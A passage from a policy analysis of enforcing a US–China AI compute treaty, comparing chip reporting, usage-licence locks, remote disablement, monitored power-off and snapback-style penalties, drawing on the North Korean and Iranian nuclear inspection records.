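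A little algebra shows how much more a penalty has to do. Let p be the chance that the others detect the violation and respond, G the gain from getting away with it, and P the loss imposed beyond restoring the balance. Cheating stops paying only if:

P > G(1 − p)/p

The extra loss must exceed a quarter of the gain if p is 80%, and 2.3 times the gain if p is 30%. Ikle therefore favoured punitive measures, such as a military build-up beyond what the treaty had prevented, and accepted that they would be expensive and would risk an arms race. In an AI treaty, such measures could also bring back the danger the treaty was meant to avoid.

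### Mutual assured AI malfunction

One rival can sabotage another's project without waiting for a vote. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base much of *Superintelligence Strategy* on this possibility. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI or lose control of a dangerous system. Each would disable the other's most threatening projects, and both would hold back because they know this. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

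A state would escalate its attacks gradually. It would start by spying on a project, then use hackers or insiders to corrupt its data or degrade its training without revealing the attack. It would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the early steps would usually be enough. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might mistake sabotage for bad luck. They also argue that a state can't easily protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still get in.

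On this view, reporting and force support each other. The threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, and inspections help attackers spare data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. They also list "joint off-switches" among the measures that could make the standoff more stable, so they treat off-switches as compatible with sabotage.

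*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and is sufficiently able to sabotage them. Reporting chips could provide much of the visibility, but the ability to sabotage is harder to guarantee. Hackers who need six months to break into a network can't stop a 90-day training run unless they are already inside, which would mean preparing attacks on members that are still obeying the treaty. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better surveillance and security could also make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

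A hidden attack is also a poor punishment, because a violator that thinks its run failed due to a software bug has no new reason to obey the treaty and may start again.

### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

Inspectors have detected violations of nuclear agreements, and other governments have had to respond. In April 1992 North Korea's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, took effect. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, but by September inspectors had found discrepancies, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022). On 9 February 1993 the inspectors demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

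According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Council "called upon" North Korea to comply, but imposed no penalty. This was 91 days after the demand for access, about as long as the example training run.

By January 1994 the director of the CIA thought North Korea might already have made one or two weapons. That October North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. Roberts notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important part in North Korea's decisions during the crisis.

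The deal collapsed after the United States said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, an admission North Korea later denied making. Within a month, the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. The penalty was fast, but it removed the benefit that had helped keep the freeze in place, and North Korea cited the suspension when it restarted its facilities. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice instead of the required three months, arguing that it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

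The board referred North Korea to the Council again in February. On 9 April, 103 days after North Korea ordered the inspectors out, the Council expressed "concern". By North Korea's own account, it finished extracting plutonium from 8,000 fuel rods by June. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the board's first finding.

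The evidence about plutonium was good enough to act on in 1993, and by 2003 North Korea was breaking its commitments openly. The main failure was in deciding how to respond. Governments disagreed and preferred negotiation, which won an eight-year freeze but left the suspected weapons unaccounted for.

### Iran, 2019 to 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran kept to its commitments at first but later resumed forbidden activities. In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France said that the breaches began in 2019, that successive IAEA reports had documented them, and that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal.

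UN sanctions nevertheless returned only on 28 September 2025, about six years after the breaches began. As in North Korea, the longest delay was in deciding to act. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had the power to restore the sanctions but did not start the process until 28 August 2025. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that this power was due to expire in October.

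The penalty was also weak, because a government already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from new ones. China told the Council that American sanctions had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and left it no choice but to reduce its compliance, although the IAEA reports show that Iran could choose how far to go.

In June 2025, before the UN sanctions returned, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended inspections. Before the strikes, Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and Davenport reports that it probably moved the material to a site too deep for American bombs to destroy. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nuclear facilities came under attack again in a second war that began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear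 watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

Force was therefore much faster than the Council, but it made the inspectors lose track of the most dangerous material. An attack on a data centre could have the same result. It would destroy chips, but the state could already have copied a partly trained model elsewhere, and the surviving chips would probably stop reporting.

### Whether reporting deters or only documents a loss

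Supporters of reporting can answer that these cases are misleading, because a government that doesn't cheat for fear of exposure leaves no crisis for historians to study. Roberts counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined in the four decades after Ikle's article, and finds that many states complied with much of what they had promised. Penalties can also deter a training run even if they would arrive after it ends. A state that expects years of isolation and a rival's build-up may decide that a slightly better model isn't worth it.

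Even an accurate report might come too late, when other governments could learn only that they had lost. This is most plausible if the finished model would give its owner a decisive advantage, such as the ability to disable other states' defences, because the owner could then resist any later penalty. Roberts also found few examples of governments restoring compliance after a serious violation, except through a change of regime. Countries that a violation doesn't threaten have little reason to take on the burden of punishing it, and may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence.

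The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how much a violator would gain from one forbidden run. Reliable evidence and a slow but certain penalty could be enough if the gain is modest, but only the fast timeline would help if it is decisive. Neither nuclear case came close to that timeline.

Punishing violations of a treaty between the United States and China may be even harder than the nuclear record suggests. North Korea and Iran are much weaker countries, and neither has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have one, so either could veto a penalty against itself, and their treaty would need another way to decide on penalties.

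### Penalties that take effect unless members stop them

The 2015 Iran deal included a mechanism, known as "snapback", that prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. One participant could notify the Council of a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to continue it, which would let the sanctions return.

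The mechanism worked as designed in September 2025. Russia and China opposed restoring the sanctions, but the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. The restored measures included an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on uranium enrichment (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

An AI treaty could copy this rule. If the inspectorate found that a member had exceeded its limit or failed to account for a large group of chips, the other members would have to stop selling it chips and cloud services after 14 days unless, for instance, three quarters of them voted not to. In the middle timeline, this would shorten the decision from 30 days to 14. If the inspectors still needed 44 days to establish the facts, a cloud cutoff could take effect on about day 58. A penalty that took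 60 days to have an effect would still come too late.

The treaty would also have to specify who can start the countdown. Snapback was automatic only after a government had chosen to use it, and that choice took about six years. If the inspectorate's finding started the countdown, no government would have to start it, but members would press the inspectors harder not to find a violation.

Opponents can also weaken a penalty after it has been reimposed. Britain reapplied 121 listings of people and organisations, according to the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025), but other countries could do this slowly or not at all. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a renewed mandate for the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. The sanctions remain in force, but the Council never approved the panel's members, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto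 US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Russia does not accept the sanctions as valid. It says the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports.

Automatic penalties also share some of an off-switch's dangers. A faulty report could cut off a lawful member, and a hostile majority could refuse to lift the penalty. But the harm would be slower, because the accused member's own chips would keep working while it argued its case. To preserve the evidence, the treaty could end the penalty as soon as reports resumed and the excess computing stopped. Otherwise, a member under sanctions might stop cooperating with the inspectors, as Iran did.

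### Locks need a response too

Even with usage licences, the members must still detect a violation and decide what to do. In the middle timeline, the members take 74 days to discover the secret run, confirm it and agree to act. If the key holder keeps signing weekly general-purpose licences until then, the violator completes about 86% of the run before its last licences expire.

Locks have a clearer advantage in an open breakout, because the key holder can stop signing licences at once. The table uses the run times calculated earlier for weekly licences with no reserve.

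| Time from open breakout to an effective penalty | No lock: run takes 90 days | 1,000 chips unlocked a day: 137 days | 100 chips unlocked a day: 416 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: 14 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Middle: 90 days | Only as the run ends | 47 days to spare | 326 days to spare |
| Slow: 545 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |

A lock therefore makes the most difference when governments would respond within months. If they can act within two weeks, reporting may be enough, and if they need a year and a half, the violator finishes the model in every case. Members would have to begin their response while the lock still appeared to be working. Waiting seven weeks to see whether it held would use up the entire 47-day margin.

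## Which design rival states could accept

A lock can delay a breakout only if the state that breaks out has already allowed the lock into its data centres. The US government can require a lock on chips sold to foreign buyers, but it can't impose one on chips China makes itself, and China can't impose one on American data centres. Both governments therefore have to agree to a design, and each will judge it partly by what the other could do with it.

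### Five tests for a mutual treaty

A treaty between rivals has to leave both sides about equally vulnerable. If only one government can stop the other's chips, the treaty is closer to an export control on the weaker party. Each side also needs to inspect the mechanism, because it can't take a rival manufacturer's word that a chip contains no second switch.

The mechanism has to protect military and commercial secrets, and any failure has to be tolerable for a member that is obeying the treaty. It also has to cover the chips that each member makes for itself, because otherwise a member could use those chips to break the treaty.

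| Test | Reporting-only chip | Usage licence | Remote command | Tamper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Good: neither side can stop the other's chips | Partial: joint signing gives each side a veto, but the side with more chips has more to lose | Poor: whoever sends commands first gains an advantage | Good: nobody outside can order a stop |
| Inspection by both sides | Partial: experts have to check the meters and firmware | Partial: they also have to confirm that the maker's own chips don't skip the licence check | Poor: a secret command is hard to tell from the official one | Partial: the trigger is simple, but physical defences are hard to verify |
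| Protection of secrets | Partial: usage totals reveal something about each side's projects | Partial: signers need similar evidence to decide what to license | Partial: a fair command needs the same evidence | Good: the device sends nothing |
| Tolerable failure | Good: chips keep working while reports are missing | Poor: lawful chips halt | Poor: a thief with the key can stop a whole fleet | Partial: a false alarm can destroy chips |
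| Home-made chips | Partial: separate meters can sit beside any maker's chips | Poor: each state has to build in a lock that its rival can hold shut | Poor: each state has to build in a switch that its rival can use | Partial: an enclosure can fit any maker's chips if the maker cooperates |

These ratings are judgements, and a government could weigh the tests differently. The tamper response rates well partly because it doesn't affect a state that leaves the casing alone.

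Secret facilities are the hardest case for chips that only report. Aarne and Petrie think even a military data centre with no outside connection could take part, if nothing left it except a short signed statement of compliance. The operator would know exactly what each statement revealed and could refuse to send it. Refusing would raise suspicion but would not stop the data centre's work.

### Whom a lock in American chips would bind

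American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. If those chips had a lock and only the US government held the key, it could stop the ones in China, but China could not stop any in the United States.

Giving both governments a veto would favour China instead. According to the Koopmanschap and Barten figures given earlier, China has about 1.1 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5% of the world's total. American companies own many times more, so the United States would lose far more computing power in a mutual shutdown. A Chinese negotiator might welcome that arrangement, but it is hard to imagine Congress approving it.

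China's own production complicates both versions. According to BTW Media, a technology news site, Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, or 41%, and Nvidia supplied 55%. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, shipped 812,000. The 4 million total is higher than the estimate of 1.1 million chips in China, probably because it includes weaker cards. Treaty negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an AI chip before they could compare inventories.

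Nvidia's share in China has since collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. A forecast in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* puts domestic companies' share of the Chinese market at about 90% in 2026. That is a weak source for an exact figure, but Huawei's orders also suggest a shift to domestic chips.

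China's output looks much smaller when measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030.

An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result while arguing that US export controls should remain. It put Huawei's computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on what it called very aggressive assumptions that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. BTW Media's count suggests that Huawei did reach 800,000 in 2025, although the two sources may count chips and cards differently.

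China therefore depends less on American chips than it did, but it still has far less computing power than it could buy if Washington allowed more sales. So China might agree to report on imported Nvidia chips in return for permission to buy more of them. It has less reason to accept a lock, since its companies can already buy unlocked, though slower, chips at home.

A deal that covered only imports would also leave a large gap. If each of Huawei's 812,000 cards from 2025 had a quarter of an H100's speed, together they would match about 200,000 H100s, twice as many as in the earlier example of a 90-day training run. A treaty would have to take these cards into account, even though they belong to many customers and would be difficult to connect for one run.

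Under an agreement between the US and China, Huawei would have to build the agreed mechanism into its own chips and let foreign inspectors check the work, and Nvidia would have to do the same. China would find it easier to let Americans inspect a reporting mechanism in a Huawei chip than to install one that let Washington stop the chip from working.

The gap in computing power also affects what each side wants from a treaty. Aarne and Petrie expect a state that is behind to demand limits that preserve the existing balance of power, and to do so early, while it still has military and economic leverage. The leading state would prefer a narrower promise, such as one that its AI won't undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Verifying that promise might require monitoring a whole country's research, whereas inspectors could check a limit on computing power with fairly simple reports.

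### What rivals have allowed in arms control

Rival states have often accepted monitoring equipment on their own territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes figures showing that the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Inspectors can tell from a broken seal that someone may have moved nuclear material, but the seal doesn't shut down the reactor.

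Earlier treaties also included ways to protect secrets. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of certain former missile factories. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, but could not go inside the factories. Inspectors could monitor a data centre's power lines and network cables in a similar way, though they would learn less about what happened inside.

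The 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Each also had to supply any equipment the other needed to play the recordings. Reporting chips would need a similar arrangement, with signed data in a format both sides can read.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries lost information about each other's forces, but their own missiles kept working. Under a treaty based on usage licences, the breakdown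 could also have stopped the equipment from working.

The closest military counterpart to a usage licence is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, especially those stationed in allied countries in Europe. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, and some versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The lock protects against theft and use by an ally or a disobedient officer. But the United States owns both the weapon and the code, so the lock gives a rival no power.

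Two governments have also shared control of a weapon. Between 1959 and 1963, launching one of Britain's Thor nuclear missiles required both a British and an American key. But those governments were close allies, and the warheads were American.

No major arms control treaty has let one rival switch off another's equipment. The draft agreement on superintelligence supports this indirectly. It lists precedents for each article, but for the one that allows remote deactivation it cites only cameras, seals, shared test data and inspectors. The closest precedent it lists is a domestic rule that American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. Ansari also notes that the IAEA works with its members' consent and can't disable nuclear facilities remotely.

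Rivals who agreed to an off-switch would be accepting something new, while reporting would extend a familiar practice. The lack of a precedent doesn't prove that they would always refuse, since most of these treaties covered missiles and reactors that had no way to accept an expiring digital licence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that, with certain preparations, the challenges of using hardware to verify limits on large-scale AI development would mostly be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. One of Baker's examples is a tamper-evident log of a chip's activity, so this optimism applies to reporting and not to locks.

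### What AI treaty proposals ask for

AI treaty proposals include off-switches more often than one would expect from the history of arms control. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals in July 2026.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| On-chip verification | 4 |
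| Kill switches | 4 |
| Offline licensing through firmware | 3 |
| Gathering chips in monitored sites | 1 |

Six of the eight proposals include some form of off-switch, either kill switches or offline licensing, and only one includes both. The four that set limits on computing, which come closest to complete agreements, all include an off-switch. The other four concentrate on verification, and two of them include neither kind.

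These totals overstate the support for off-switches. Koopmanschap and Barten count a proposal as including a measure if it contains any policy of that type. The proposal with both kinds of off-switch is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a broad survey of possible measures, which says firmware licensing on current chips may not withstand a state. The comparison also covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so it can't show whether governments would agree to any of these measures.

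In a taxonomy published in April 2026, Ansari rates remote disablement as needing further research technically and as "speculative" politically. The category includes chips that shut down on command and chips that stop working when their licence isn't renewed. Ansari argues that whoever could disable the chips would gain geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable, and that better engineering alone can't remove this objection.

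Even so, Ansari considers remote disablement a strong fit for a treaty between two states, provided they share the authority to use it, because it would give them leverage after the chips had been sold. Researchers have suggested ways to share that authority, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

The draft agreement on superintelligence avoids giving either superpower control over the other. It permits remote deactivation by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, and the council can take active decisions only by consensus. Read together, these rules would let either country veto a command to disable its own chips. The two could still act together against a third country, but the switch would work against the states best able to build dangerous AI only if the violator consented.

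### Gathering the chips and cutting the power

The same draft offers a physical alternative that needs no new hardware. Each member would have to place every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies as well as large developers. Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them and use them remotely.

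Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would monitor the sites continuously with cameras and by measuring power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not establish from this monitoring that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

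This arrangement does well on several of the five tests. It works equally well for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, including old ones. There is no key to steal, and a mistaken order leads to an argument with inspectors before anyone cuts power. The owner can restore power as soon as the two sides resolve the dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because the operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point.

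The owner's control of the power is also the main weakness of monitored power-off. North Korea's nuclear freeze similarly relied on IAEA seals and cameras, and the country restarted its reactor about two months after removing the seals. A data centre could restart the same day, so monitored power-off would not slow a breakout and would mainly ensure that other governments noticed it.

Gathering the chips could help those governments respond because, according to the draft, concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A state might refuse to join for the same reason, since it would be giving its rivals a list of targets. Foreign inspectors inside military data centres would be another obstacle. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, but says this unequal treatment might look unfair.

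The rules on powering off chips also favour the two superpowers. A technical body would decide whether the monitoring was good enough, and each member of the Executive Council could veto that body's decisions. China or the United States might therefore be able to block an order to power off its own chips, but smaller members could not.

Inspectors could also limit the chips' data connections instead of switching the chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry enough data to answer users' questions, but too little for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code, and a hospital could keep using its AI system. But better training methods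 could weaken the restriction. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Both methods could start well before secure reporting chips are available. The draft agreement, using estimates from *Secure, Governable Chips*, projects that on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on people at the sites.

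### Combining reports and locks

The major powers could report to each other and put locks only in the chips they export to other countries. That would spare them the hardest part of the negotiation, but importing countries would have to accept a control that both suppliers had rejected for themselves. If only the United States locked its exports, buyers would have a reason to turn to Huawei, although its small output would limit how many could switch for now. If China locked its exports too, most buyers would have little choice but to accept the locks.

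A related plan has no lock and instead offers countries access to chips in return for accepting oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would track their most advanced chips and accept safeguards from an international agency. Countries that stayed out would lose access to such chips. As written, the plan aims to limit adversaries' access, particularly China's, so it would have to change considerably before China could join as an equal.

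Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to make export locks less threatening. A licence could be valid if any one of several major states signed it, so a buyer in Malaysia would lose its chips only if all of them refused. This would protect the buyer from pressure by a single supplier, but a violator would need only one friendly signer. Another version would lock a chip unless it could show it was near an approved server. Whoever ran the server could shut out a whole region, but could not single out one customer. Chips could also be built to always let small clusters, and certain models already judged safe, run.

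Jointly signed licences would give each major power a veto over the other's computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it often. It would be meant to give the state that is behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. That makes the idea attractive to China but unattractive to the United States as long as the United States leads. They also mention a narrower veto covering only training runs that go beyond existing models, but this would be harder to build because the chips would have to recognise those runs.

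The draft agreement gives a similar veto to people. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A refusal by either side blocks one project and leaves the rest of the data centre running, so it does less damage than withholding a general-purpose licence. But the hardware would not stop an owner who went ahead without approval.

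A treaty could also begin with reporting and add enforcement later, if every member agreed. Petrie and colleagues describe how this might happen with flexHEG. Companies would first adopt similar hardware to protect their models from theft, and governments might then require it in some exported chips. If the major powers later wanted a treaty, they could use the existing system as a stopgap while experts from each side examined its design documents and source code. The experts would investigate any choice the designers could not justify, then work on a new design that both sides approved. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a US government AI project include a team to develop verification technology and pursue international standards for it, which would give this work an earlier start.

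Enforcement could begin with locks that each state places on itself, which Petrie and colleagues call "binding commitments". An owner would set a rule on its own chips for a fixed period and could not remove it early. Others could verify that the rule was in force, but no rival would hold a key to the lock.

Suppose each commitment lasts C days and members renew theirs every R days. A state that stops renewing is still bound for at least:

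C − R days

If members made 180-day commitments and renewed them every 90 days, a missed renewal would give the others at least 90 days' warning. When a commitment ran out, the chips would become unrestricted rather than stop working, so a dispute could not shut down a lawful data centre. The method would still fail if a state broke the lock or disguised its training run. It could also hold back an honest rival, whose own chips might stay bound for up to 180 days after the violator had escaped its restrictions. Shorter commitments would reduce that danger but give less warning.

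Waiting too long to develop locks could remove the option of using them. *Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, mechanisms begun in April 2026 would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can require such features because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari suggests that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Members that wanted to keep the option of enforcement would therefore have to fund research on locks during the reporting stage, but a suspicious government might take that research as a sign that locks were coming whether it consented or not.
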